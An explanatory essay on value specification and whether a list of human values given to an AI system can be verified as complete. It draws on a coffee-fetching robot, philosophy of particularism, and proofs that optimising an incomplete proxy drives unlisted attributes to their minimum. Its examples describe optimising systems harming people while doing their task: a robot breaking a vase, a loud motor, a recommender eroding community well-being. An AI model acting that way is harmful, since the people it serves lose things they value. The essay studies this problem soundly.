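# Verifying that a specification of human values is complete

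## What a value specification is, and what it would mean for one to be complete

Any machine that chooses between actions needs some basis for ranking them. A value specification is whatever supplies that basis. It can be a formula, a function learned from examples, a written document, or a procedure for finding out what people want. The wider task of getting human values into a machine is called value loading, a term that Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so must find a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, that matches this goal. Yudkowsky describes the difficulty as "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted".

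Both men were thinking of machines far more capable than people, but the difficulty already arises with much simpler ones. Much of the literature on it uses the phrase "value alignment", which has no agreed meaning, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). The narrower term "value specification" refers to the thing that does the ranking, and we can ask whether anything is missing from that thing.

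### A robot that fetches coffee

Suppose a household buys a robot to fetch coffee, and the designer's formula gives it ten points if coffee reaches the user and subtracts one point for every minute the trip takes. The formula lists two attributes, or respects in which situations can differ: whether the coffee arrived and how long it took. Every other attribute of the kitchen is unlisted, including the colour of the mug and the condition of a vase that stands on the shortest route. If the route through the vase takes three minutes and the detour takes four, the short route scores seven and the detour six, so a robot that follows the formula knocks the vase over. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used a similar example of a box-moving robot and a vase in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and observed that an objective concerned with one aspect of a room "may implicitly express indifference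 over other aspects of the environment".

Engineers call this kind of formula a reward function. It assigns a number to each situation, and in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the system adjusts its behaviour to make the total as high as it can.

Instead of writing a formula, the household could watch pairs of deliveries, pick the better one each time, and let a program fit a function to the choices. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, call this sort of approach bottom-up, and contrast it with the top-down approach, in which the designer states the principles at the outset. A page of instructions in plain English would also be a specification, and so would some procedures. Ernest Davis proposed one in a criticism of Bostrom's book, reproduced in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 20*. The designer names a collection of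 admirable people, now dead, and instructs the machine to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. Nobody writes a list of attributes under this procedure. The specification includes whichever ones those people would have taken into account, and the person who adopts it may be unable to name them.

The coffee-fetching robot, a long-standing example in AI research, shows that designers choose a model's features before they write a reward function for it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot using six features: its location (five possibilities), the tidiness of the laboratory (five levels), and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. These features allow 400 possible situations (5 × 5 × 2⁴). None of them records whether a vase is broken, so no reward function written in the model's terms could distinguish an office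 with a broken vase from the same office with an intact one, however carefully someone chose the reward values.

### Why something is missing from the list

The designer of the coffee robot may have considered the colour of the mug and left it out because she judged it unimportant. Boutilier and colleagues remark that decision analysts often build a model by hand and ignore whatever they think is irrelevant, and nobody could build a model without leaving something out.

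Or she may have forgotten the vase. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because nobody thought about the rug at design time. She may also have left something out because she could not have known about it when she wrote the specification, however careful she was. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, imagine a system that prescribes a drug until a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful.

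Omissions can also be deliberate. A designer can know that vases, furniture and people's shins matter, yet leave them out because she relies on a default rule for whatever the list does not mention, such as "change nothing that the task does not require you to change". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, takes this approach to side effects, favoring a general heuristic against causing them. Contracts have long had similar gaps. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) match the reasons economists give for these gaps with reasons a specification may be incomplete: mistakes with designer error, terms that are hard to enforce with sources of value that are hard to measure, and the cost of thinking and drafting with the cost of engineering.

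The finished formula, "ten points minus the minutes", is the same whether the designer dismissed an item (the mug), forgot it (the vase), or left it to a rule written somewhere else (the shins). To tell these cases apart, an inspector has to ask her or look at her notes.

### Too narrow and too wide

A list can go wrong in two ways, by omitting things that belong or including things that don't. Textbooks on reasoning draw this distinction for definitions. The University of Hong Kong's *Evaluating definitions* calls a definition too narrow if it fails to cover things it should. For example, defining religion as worship of a god who created the universe excludes Jainism. A definition is too wide if it covers things it should not, as when defining a chair as "a piece of furniture for sitting" includes benches. A definition can have both faults. Defining a chair as "a piece of furniture for sitting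 which has four legs" still includes some benches and also excludes three-legged chairs.

A value specification is too narrow if it omits an attribute that matters, and too wide if it includes a spurious item, one that carries weight but should carry none. Suppose the household teaches the robot by demonstration, and an apple happens to lie beside the laptop every time. When the user steers the mug away from the laptop, the learning program may learn to avoid apples. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) includes an apple among the distractors in its simulated coffee-carrying task, along with a bowl, a fork and a marker pen, and its method pushes the weights on such objects towards zero.

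### The definition of completeness

Let x and y be situations. Write L(x) for the values that all the listed attributes take in x, and V(x) for the true value of x, by the standards of the people whom the system serves. A specification is complete when, for every x and y,

L(x) = L(y) implies V(x) = V(y).

A value specification is complete if any two situations that are alike in every listed attribute are equally valuable. Equivalently, someone who knew only the listed attributes of a situation would have all the information needed to work out its value. The closest concept in the technical literature is what Innes and Lascarides call the scope of a reward function, the set of variables that determine the reward. Their learner starts out aware of only part of the scope and learns the rest with help from an expert. They assume this expert is cooperative, infallible and fully informed about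 the true problem, but designers of a household robot have no such expert.

The coffee robot's formula does not meet the definition because it fails to distinguish between delivering coffee in three minutes with the vase intact and doing so with the vase broken, which differ in value. Two deliveries that differ only in the colour of the mug are not a counterexample if nobody cares about the colour. A complete specification can therefore leave out any number of details, as long as they make no difference to value.

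This definition agrees with the idea of an omission once "matters" has a precise sense. Say that an attribute matters if there are two situations that differ in it alone and differ in value. An unlisted attribute that matters then refutes completeness at once, because the two situations agree on the whole list. The converse also holds. If x and y agree on the list but differ in value, turn x into y by changing the unlisted attributes one at a time. The value differs between the start and the end, so it must change at some step, and the attribute altered at that step is an omission. (The argument takes for granted that every combination along the way is a possible situation, and that the attributes together describe a situation fully.)

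A complete list stays complete if it also includes items that don't belong, such as the apple. A list of every attribute in the kitchen would therefore trivially satisfy the definition.

The definition relies on V, which is an idealisation. Sotala, in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, points out that people's preferences are inconsistent, that people want things they would rather not want, and that their values change, whereas a utility function stays fixed once defined. If the user has no settled view on whether a chipped vase is worse than cold coffee, the definition gives no answer for pairs of situations that depend on that comparison. It still works for the many pairs on which the user's view is clear, which usually include an intact vase versus a smashed one.

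### Two weaker standards

The condition is strict if read literally. If a flatmate with a nut allergy keeps the red mug for herself, then the mug's colour sometimes matters, and a list that omits colour is incomplete, even though it usually makes no difference.

One relaxation permits a tolerance, ε:

L(x) = L(y) implies |V(x) − V(y)| ≤ ε.

If the household measures value in the formula's points and sets ε at half a point, a mild preference for the blue mug, worth a fifth of a point, does not violate the condition, but the vase does. Small preferences can add up, however. Five unlisted ones worth a fifth of a point each can make two deliveries that look identical on the list differ by a whole point, which violates the condition. Meeting the condition limits the loss. If the specification gives every combination of listed attributes a score between the lowest and highest true values that go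 with that combination, each score is wrong by at most ε, and the situation with the highest score falls short of the best available one by at most 2ε (author's own calculation).

Research on simplified models for planning has similar results for long sequences of actions. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) proves that a system can group states together and still act nearly optimally if the values of the best courses of action from those states are within ε of one another. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives four ways to group states, each with a loss bounded by a function of ε. These theorems start from true values that somebody could in principle compute, so they show how far a given tolerance would limit the loss, but not how the household would learn that it has met that tolerance.

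A weaker condition requires only that L(x) = L(y) implies V(x) = V(y) for x and y in R, the set of situations that the system could bring about. A vase behind locked glass that the robot cannot open then doesn't need to be considered. The temperature of the coffee matters to the user, but it may not need to be considered separately either. If every cup starts equally hot and cools at the same rate, the time taken already determines how warm the coffee is when it arrives.

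*CAMPs* (2020), a paper on efficient planning, offers a precedent here too. It distinguishes variables that are relevant to reward at all from those that are relevant within a given context, and its simplified models keep only the second kind. The models also assign a reward of minus infinity to any step outside the context. This penalty is essential because a list of variables that is complete for one set of situations may be incomplete for others.

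It is easy to get R wrong. In an experiment in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), a program inferred a person's preferences from the state of the room around her. The program gave one vase a weight close to zero because the vase was nowhere near her shortest path, but it was on the robot's path and the robot broke it. The situations that count are those the robot can get into, which can differ from those a person would ever encounter. A specification that meets only a weaker standard, or that misses something entirely, may still be adequate, meaning that using it leads to acceptable results.

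### The list, the weights and the machine

Completeness concerns only what is on the list, so a complete specification can still give an item too little weight. Suppose the designer adds the missing penalty for breaking the vase but sets it at half a point. The short route now scores six and a half and the detour scores six, so the robot still breaks the vase. The penalty must be more than one point to change the robot's route.

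Merker and colleagues use this separation. In their model, reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the laptop, the distance to the human and the tilt of the cup. They assume a set of candidate features from the start, and the robot has to learn the weights. If a user attends closely to the laptop while demonstrating and hardly at all to the bystander, the weight on the bystander will be unreliable, even though the bystander was on the list. *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (2013) gives an older example, in which the designers of a refuse-collecting robot had counted annoyance to people from the outset but revised the weights after finding that the robot was disrupting classes and meetings. The form of the function can also be wrong. A formula that adds points for hot coffee to points for a clean cup cannot express that coffee in a filthy cup is worth nothing.

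A machine can also fail to follow a correct specification. Amodei and colleagues classify these failures separately, as cases where the formal objective is right but the system misbehaves because its training data were poor or its model too crude. A robot with a perfect reward function may still not recognise a glass vase against a bright window. Completeness concerns the first two of three tasks that one commenter in *Superintelligence 20* distinguishes: working out what we want, writing it down formally, and making it what motivates the machine.

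A proxy is the objective a system actually pursues, which stands in for the true values. Gabriel and Ghazavi give the example of a designer who judges a cleaning robot by visible dirt because looking under the furniture takes too long. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) covers both proxies that omit an attribute people care about and proxies that respond to every such attribute but still rank outcomes wrongly.

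How much a faulty proxy matters depends on optimisation, the search among possible actions or outcomes for the one that scores highest. Cross and colleagues represent the strength of optimisation by a number k. In one version of their model, each outcome's probability is weighted by e raised to the power k times its score. If three equally likely outcomes score 0, 0.5 and 1, the highest-scoring one occurs about 51 per cent of the time when k is 1 and more than 99 per cent when k is 10 (author's own arithmetic). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that if the score completely represents what people want, it is safe to assume that better optimisation produces more value. The same search can work against anything the score leaves out.

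### The question for whoever signs off

Someone eventually has to decide whether the robot's specification is good enough to use. Can she confirm that it contains everything important without also checking what it leaves out?

One simple answer is yes, because the list is finite. She can take each item in turn, ask whether it belongs there and has the right weight, and approve the specification once every item has passed. People inspect budgets and building plans in much this way. The opposite answer is that she can never tell from the list alone. Anything absent from it might matter, so she would have to check everything, down to the colour of the mugs. She could never approve the specification, because the attributes of even one kitchen have no obvious end.

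## Why a claim of completeness is a claim about what was left out

Checking each item on a list cannot show that the list is complete. Suppose two households buy the coffee robot and both specify ten points for coffee minus one point per minute. The first cares only about prompt coffee, and its vase is an unwanted gift. The second also cares about its vase, an heirloom. An inspector asks each household whether coffee belongs on the list, whether a minute's delay is worth a point, and whether either item should be removed. She gets the same answers from both, because the households differ only in how they feel about the vase and none of her questions concern it. She therefore approves both specifications, although only the first household's is complete.

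### The argument

A specification of values is incomplete exactly when two situations can be alike in every attribute it lists but differ in value. Something it doesn't list must then account for the difference. This assumes what philosophers call supervenience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines roughly as the thesis that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference. Philosophers typically accept it even when they disagree about what moral properties are.

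Since x and y agree on the whole list, they can differ only in unlisted attributes. Claiming that a specification is complete therefore means claiming that differences in unlisted attributes never affect value by themselves. Any evidence or argument for that claim has to be about the unlisted attributes.

Evidence can support a claim of completeness without identifying what was left out. Suppose the user rates two hundred deliveries over a year, and her ratings closely match the formula. During that year visitors came and went, the furniture moved and the seasons changed, but the match held, which is some evidence that such things matter little to her. Two hundred ratings from a bare test kitchen could match the formula just as closely, with the same times and scores, but they would provide much less support because hardly anything unlisted varied. The record of the person who drew up the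 list is also evidence. If that person's last ten specifications turned out to lack nothing, there is reason to expect few surprises from the eleventh.

So the inspector doesn't necessarily have to check every detail. Mathematicians know that the sum of any two even numbers is even without having tried every pair.

### Lists, and the premise that nothing is missing

Russell (1918), in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, treated every general proposition as a denial that something exists. For example, "All men are mortal" denies that an immortal man exists. A claim of completeness has the same form because it denies that a counterexample pair exists.

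Russell argued in *Lecture 5* of the series that nobody can infer a general fact from particular facts alone, however many there are. Someone who tries to prove that all men are mortal by checking them one by one also needs the premise that he has checked all men, and that premise is itself general. Anyone who counts the people in a room similarly assumes that she can see all of them, though someone may be under a table, and a census taker who has searched properly assumes that there is nobody he didn't see. Russell thought that observation could never prove such an assumption, because that would require perceiving something that, by hypothesis, nobody perceives. In the opening lecture, he held that even a list of every particular fact about the universe would be an incomplete description of it until its author added that these were all the particular facts there are.

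Russell also concluded that general facts exist in addition to particular ones, which is a separate and more debatable claim. The inspector needs only his point about inference. If she confirms that twelve items belong on a list, it doesn't follow that no other item belongs there. Even if she confirmed a hundred, she would still need the premise that the list contains every item that belongs. But Russell was asking what follows with certainty. A careful census can still be good evidence of how many people live in a country, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the census takers searched.

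Richard Holton named the missing premise in "Principles and Particularisms", his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), in response to what he calls the supersession argument. The argument is that, given any principle on which actions of some non-moral description are good, we can always think of a further feature that would make such an action bad. If we amend the principle to allow for that feature, we can think of another, and so on. This is a problem for anyone who wants to deduce a moral conclusion, because a valid deduction stays valid when we add a premise. Suppose "this is a killing" and "killing is wrong" seem to establish that an act was wrong. If learning that it was self-defence overturns that conclusion, the original argument can't have been valid.

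To fix this, Holton adds a premise, "That's it", which states that no other true moral principle, together with the facts, supersedes the ones in the argument. He also adds the clause to the principle itself, which becomes "if something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it". If we then learn that the killing was in self-defence, the argument is still valid, but its "That's it" premise is false.

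Less contentious reasoning also needs the premise that nothing has been left out. Suppose you think you should talk to the most influential person at a party. A list of guests and how influential each one is won't tell you whom to approach unless you also know that it includes everybody. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the pleasure and pain they cause, has to know that she has listed every pleasure and pain each action would cause. Holton observes that this premise is hidden in the phrase "total utility".

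He concedes that "That's it" will often be highly contentious, and that nobody can be certain of it if there are infinitely many relevant facts and principles. But he also calls it "eminently falsifiable", because a single overlooked fact can refute it. Likewise, a single counterexample pair is enough to show that a value specification is incomplete, though no number of passed checks can prove that it is complete.

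A claim of completeness covers much more than Holton's premise, which concerns the facts of one case. He can dismiss merely possible complications because the action under discussion doesn't have them. Similarly, a user looking round her own kitchen one morning may be right to conclude that nothing else there matters. But the designer of a robot that will work in thousands of kitchens is committed to something like "That's it" for all of them, every morning, and can't dismiss a complication just because it is absent today.

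### Four kinds of support

The most direct way to support a claim about everything unlisted is to check all of it. The office robot with 400 possible situations shows that this can be practical. Suppose its reward depends only on the four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. Those facts divide the 400 situations into 16 groups of 25, and the inspector can compare one member of each group with the other 24. That takes 16 × 24 = 384 comparisons (author's own arithmetic). If every comparison comes out equal, the specification is complete for the model. This doesn't show that the model contains everything that matters. If the model omits a vase, for example, comparisons within it can't reveal whether the vase matters.

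Sampling lets the inspector draw a general conclusion from a selection of cases. The inspector picks pairs of deliveries that match on every listed attribute and asks the user whether one is better. Real kitchens have attributes that nobody has named, so pairs drawn from them can reveal an omission no one had thought of. But if one pair in a hundred is a counterexample, a random sample of a hundred pairs will contain none about 37 per cent of the time (author's own arithmetic). The result also applies only to kitchens like those in the sample, and a rare omission may be more serious than a common one.

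An argument from structure appeals to how situations or values are put together. The temperature of the coffee was a small example, since nobody has to compare temperatures if the delivery time already fixes them. The same reasoning covers anything else that the listed attributes determine, even things nobody has thought of, because two situations that match on every listed attribute must also match on those things. A hedonist, who believes that only pleasure and pain have value in themselves, can make a broader argument of this kind, which is exactly as strong as the case for hedonism. She can say that if her specification lists all the pleasure and pain in a situation, then everything else, including vases and mugs, can matter only through its effects on that pleasure and pain.

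The last kind of support is a limit on what the system can reach. If the robot is bolted to the counter and its arm cannot reach the shelf, then no two situations it can bring about differ in whether the vase is broken. This supports only the weaker standard, completeness over the set R, but engineers can measure the length of an arm more easily than what people care about.

### A proof that covers everything unlisted

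Logic offers a conclusive argument from structure. A truth function takes inputs that are each true or false, and returns true or false. AND returns true only when both its inputs are true, and NOT returns the opposite of its input. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a function can return either answer for each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different functions. That makes 16 functions for two inputs, 256 for three, and 4,294,967,296 for five. The claim that AND and NOT are enough to express all of them, for any number of inputs, is a claim that a list of two items is complete, and nobody could check it by going through the functions.

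The proof starts with the truth table of an arbitrary truth function, which has one row for each combination of inputs. For each row where the function is true, we build an expression that is true only in that row by joining the inputs with AND and putting NOT before those that are false there. Joining these expressions with OR gives an expression that is true in exactly the rows where the function is true. We then eliminate OR by replacing "A OR B" with the equivalent NOT (NOT A AND NOT B). If the function is never true, we use p AND NOT p instead.

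Take the function that is true when exactly one of p and q is true. Two rows of its table have the answer "true", and they give the expressions p AND NOT q, and NOT p AND q. Joining them with OR and then removing the OR gives

NOT (NOT (p AND NOT q) AND NOT (NOT p AND q)).

The same method can prove that something is missing. Any expression built from its inputs with AND alone is true when all the inputs are true. NOT p is false when p is true, so no combination of ANDs, however long, can express it.

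The proof can begin with an arbitrary truth function because every truth function, including those nobody has written down, is by definition a finite table of trues and falses. A comparable proof about a value specification would have to begin with an arbitrary thing that could matter to a person, and we would need to know enough about its form to continue. Hedonism supplies such a starting point, but it relies on a controversial premise.

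### Twenty attributes

Assumptions about form can also reduce the work of inspection when they don't eliminate it. Suppose a model of a kitchen has twenty yes-or-no attributes, and the specification lists five of them. By the argument in the previous section, if a counterexample exists, there is also one in which only a single unlisted attribute changes. An inspector who assumes nothing about how value depends on the attributes can test every such change. For each of the fifteen unlisted attributes, the other nineteen have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible combinations, so she needs 15 × 2¹⁹ = 7,864,320 comparisons. At one a minute, day and night, this would take almost fifteen years.

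She can do better by grouping the situations, as with the office robot. Sorting the 1,048,576 possible situations by the five listed attributes gives 32 groups. Comparing one chosen member of each group with each remaining situation in that group takes 1,048,544 comparisons, or about two years.

If value is a sum of separate contributions, each attribute adds the same amount whatever the rest of the kitchen is like. She then needs to test each unlisted attribute only once, which makes 15 comparisons and takes a quarter of an hour. An assumption between these extremes is that attributes can interact, but only in pairs. For example, a wet floor might matter only when a child is in the room. She then needs 195 comparisons: 15 for the unlisted attributes alone, 75 for each of them combined with each listed attribute, and 105 for the pairs of unlisted attributes.

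The inspector needs a reason to believe whichever assumption she uses. Simple addition already failed for hot coffee in a filthy cup, where the dirt cancels the value of the heat.

Even the largest of these counts covers only the fifteen unlisted attributes that somebody has already named. Suppose nobody thought of a twenty-first attribute, such as a flatmate's nut allergy, and no one in the test kitchen has an allergy. The specification could pass all 7,864,320 comparisons and still be incomplete. If someone then mentions the allergy, the number of single changes to test rises to 16 × 2²⁰ = 16,777,216.

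### Facts that reverse other facts

Moral philosophers have long disputed how far interactions extend in human values. Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, which in its strongest form is the view that there are no defensible moral principles. His main argument rests on the holism of reasons, which he defines in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) as the view that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even an opposing reason.

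The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives several examples of reasons that change with context. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you also believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. It then gives no support to "red" at all, rather than weak support that stronger reasons outweigh. Similarly, illegality usually counts against an action, but it can count in favour when the action is a protest against a law that intrudes on private life.

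The coffee robot can have the same problem. Suppose the user is fasting before an operation and nobody has listed fasting as an attribute. Delivering coffee, normally worth ten points, now does harm. If the inspector compares a fasting day with an ordinary day and no coffee happens to arrive on either, she may find no difference in value and conclude that fasting doesn't matter. Someone who assumed that the values of attributes simply add up would stop testing there. The 195 comparisons would reveal the problem because they test fasting together with delivery, but they would miss an attribute that matters only when two others are present.

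Particularists expect no such ceiling. As Berker (2007) explains in *Particular Reasons*, they deny that anyone could state in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason. They also deny that any finite rule, such as addition, fixes how reasons combine into a verdict. Berker replies that without a rule of combination it is hard to make sense of one consideration "counting in favour" of an action. If he is right, there is some rule, but the inspector still doesn't know whether it is as simple as addition.

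Generalists, who think that morality does depend on principles, have replied that reversals alone don't show that the list of relevant considerations is endless. Holton gives the example of a compost heap. Alkaline material is good for a heap that is too acid and bad for one that is already alkaline. A finite set of principles could still cover composting, as long as it included the state of the heap as well as the material. Holton says the argument for particularism about principles also needs the premise that there are infinitely many relevant considerations, although a number too large to survey would raise much the same worry.

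Dancy claims that there is "no limit to the number of properties which can on occasion be important", and Margaret Little, another particularist, holds that even the colour of a shoelace can matter morally, given a rich enough story. McKeever and Ridge (2007), who quote both in *Turning on Default Reasons*, point out that a determined generalist can accept this. A utilitarian agrees that shoelace colour can affect the consequences of an action, and a Kantian agrees that someone might have made a promise about it. On either view the shoelace matters because of something else. If the specification already lists the pain an action causes and the promises it breaks, different laces don't make two situations unequal if they are alike in those respects. Shoelaces make the list incomplete only if they can matter directly, and the stories don't show that. *Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of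 Dancy's book, raises a similar objection, that his examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. It also puts forward a principle that looks hard to reverse, that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action.

Another generalist tactic is to build the exceptions into the principle. A promise is a reason to act, provided the act is not immoral, nobody extracted the promise by force, and so on. Dancy answers that this process has no obvious stopping point, and that it confuses reasons with enabling conditions. The absence of force allows a promise to be a reason to act, but isn't a reason itself. That distinction may matter a great deal in a theory of reasons, but someone compiling a list needs to include both, because an enabling condition can also alter the value of a situation. The lack of a stopping point is the more troubling objection.

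The considerations might still be finite in number. According to *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Dancy responds that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were identical to being a pleasure without malice, for example, the corresponding principle would be no accident. An inspector might accept a list that is complete by accident, since it is still complete. But she could not establish its completeness by an argument from structure. She would have to rely on exhaustive checking or sampling, or keep the system away from the cases that worried her.

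McKeever and Ridge also argue, in a book, that we have reason to expect a finite list because people with good moral judgment cope reliably with situations they have never met. This would be hard to explain if the things that matter followed no finite pattern. Their critics answer that people gain knowledge in other areas without principles, and that even wise people can fail in utterly novel circumstances. The argument is therefore weakest in those circumstances, which are where it is most needed for a machine that can do unusual things.

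### Completeness in the design of chips

Hardware engineers also ask whether a specification is complete. A formal specification of a chip is a machine-readable description of correct and incorrect behaviour. Greaves's Cambridge lecture notes *Is a formal specification complete?*, dated 2008 to 2015, give two definitions of completeness. Under the stricter definition, a complete specification describes all allowable behaviours and prohibits all others. Under the alternative, it describes all observable behaviours and does not restrict how the chip produces them internally.

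Most formal specifications of the time were not complete by the first of these definitions. Engineers typically listed assertions that certain bad things never happen and a few that certain good things eventually do. Such a list could still permit behaviour the designer knew to be wrong. He could keep adding assertions, but Greaves asks, "when does he stop?"

Prohibiting every unlisted behaviour makes the specification complete by decree, since every behaviour then has a verdict. This guards against harmful behaviour that nobody foresaw, but it risks forbidding something useful. The listed behaviours still have the problem of the fasting user, because a rule that permits delivering coffee permits it on the morning of her operation.

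The definition in terms of observable behaviours depends on the system having a known boundary. Engineers know which signals enter and leave a chip, so they know what kind of thing the specification has to describe, just as logicians know that every truth function can be written as a table. The consequences that members of a household might care about have no such boundary.

Even with that advantage, the engineers had no widely accepted measure of how close a set of assertions came to completeness. Greaves reports only ad hoc ones, such as the percentage of the chip's reachable states that the tests had covered. That percentage is at least taken from a definite total, which the chip's design determines. The inspector in the kitchen can count the attributes she has checked, but she has no total to compare them with.

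## What happens to omitted values when a system optimises the rest

A system that searches for the highest score changes things its formula omits whenever doing so raises the score, however small the gain and however much the people concerned lose. An omission would do little harm if the robot instead left alone whatever its formula failed to mention. The heirloom vase would stay on its shelf, and the household would merely get no help looking after it.

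In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to the Edge conversation *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimises over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

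The coffee robot's motor shows why the settings tend to be extreme. Suppose a trip takes two and a half minutes at 80 per cent of full speed and two minutes at full speed, so the formula scores the trips at 7.5 and 8. The motor gets louder as it speeds up, but the formula has no term for noise. The robot therefore runs the motor at full speed, where it is loudest, to gain half a point, even though the user might have given up three points for a quieter trip.

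The word "often" matters in Russell's remark because omitted variables are at risk only if the robot can raise its score by changing them. The position of a picture on the wall has no effect on the delivery time, so the robot gains nothing by moving it.

### A model of competing goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model in which everything people value can be traded in this way. A state of the world is a set of L numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. Her utility, U, goes up whenever any of these numbers goes up. A second function, C, represents limited resources and goes up in the same way. Only states in which C is zero or less are possible, so once the resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

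The person gives the robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot starts from some initial state and moves through possible states, increasing the proxy towards its maximum, or indefinitely if it has none. The model doesn't specify the route, so a result that holds for every route holds for any optimisation algorithm. Every attribute in the model matters by construction, so any attribute missing from the proxy is an omission rather than a harmless gap like the colour of the mug.

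Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum in that state. The theorem covers any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it lists. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has settled on a state where some unlisted attribute is above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. The robot could then use those resources to increase a listed attribute, which would raise the proxy. The state therefore didn't have the highest proxy value available, so the robot would not have settled there.

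The unlisted attribute works like a savings account that nobody is guarding. The robot has no hostility to it, and the proof needs none.

### Recommending content

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and true utility is A + B + C + D. Attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the four attributes to sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take more effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer lists only A and B.

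The paper describes a system that starts with a random or chronological ranking, which gives high diversity and well-being. Suppose attributes A, B, C and D start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can fall below zero, and the system raises A and B together while lowering C and D together. The starting values, the floor and the arithmetic are this report's own.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
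|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what the designer hoped. Revenue and engagement start so low that they rise a lot for a small loss of diversity and well-being, and utility climbs from 16 to 20, the highest value the constraint allows. After that, each further gain in revenue and engagement requires a larger loss of diversity and well-being, and utility is back to 16 by (7, 7, 1, 1). In the final stretch, the system gives up two points of diversity and well-being for about 0.14 points of revenue and engagement.

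A designer who watches only the proxy sees it rise throughout. She would have to measure diversity or well-being to find out that anything had gone wrong, and she left them out of the proxy partly because they are hard to measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example with every possible pair of listed attributes, and each time the system eventually reduced utility. Listing more attributes gives a better result. The designer starts with a utility of 16 and ends with 10 if she lists one attribute, 14.1 if she lists two, 17.3 if she lists three, and 20 if she lists all four (author's own arithmetic). So when attributes can't fall below a fixed minimum, an incomplete list can produce less utility than a complete one and still leave the designer better off than when she started.

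### Loss without a limit

The loss in that example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Other things people care about can fall much further, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns attributes of this kind.

The theorem requires that for every level of utility u, however low, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, meaning that it includes its own edges and fits inside a box of finite size. Changing the world far enough in any one direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. When this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any unlisted attribute, there is a floor on that attribute low enough that fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or below.

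The proof builds on the swap in the first theorem. Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states worth at least u, some state has the highest proxy score. If the floor on an unlisted attribute is low enough, the robot can lower that attribute from this state and spend the freed resources on a listed one, which raises the proxy score further. A robot that maximises the proxy must therefore reach a state that scores higher than every state worth at least u, so its final state is worth less than u.

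The condition is also necessary. If the set is not compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy and a route for the robot along which the proxy goes as high as possible while utility keeps returning to at least u.

The theorem first fixes a level of utility, then sets a floor on the attributes low enough for utility to fall to that level. It therefore rules out a general assurance that an incomplete proxy will do only limited damage, whatever it omits. But an inspector who knows that an unlisted attribute can fall only a little cannot conclude from the theorem that leaving it out will be a disaster.

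Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition, their Proposition 1. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the rate at which utility rises with it divided by the rate at which it uses up resources:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly how much the person gets from spending a little more on it. Compactness follows if three conditions hold. First, every attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and tends towards zero. Second, U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute. Third, every attribute always uses resources at some minimum rate. The first condition combines two familiar ideas from economics, that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last and costs more to obtain.

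A world with two goods meets all these requirements. Let utility be a + b, let the constraint be

eᵃ + a + eᵇ + b ≤ 4,

and list only a. The sensitivity of a is 1/(eᵃ + 1), which falls towards zero as a grows, and b follows the same rule. The best state has a = b = 0.443, with a utility of 0.89. If the robot lowers b to −10, it can raise a to about 2.45, and utility falls to about −7.6. With b at −100, a reaches only 4.6 and utility is about −95 (author's own arithmetic).

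The trade gets so bad because the sensitivities to the two goods diverge. At the best state both are 0.39, so moving resources from one good to the other makes almost no difference. When b is −10, spending a unit of resources on a adds about 0.08 points, while taking that unit from b removes almost a whole point. The robot keeps trading because every such trade still raises the proxy.

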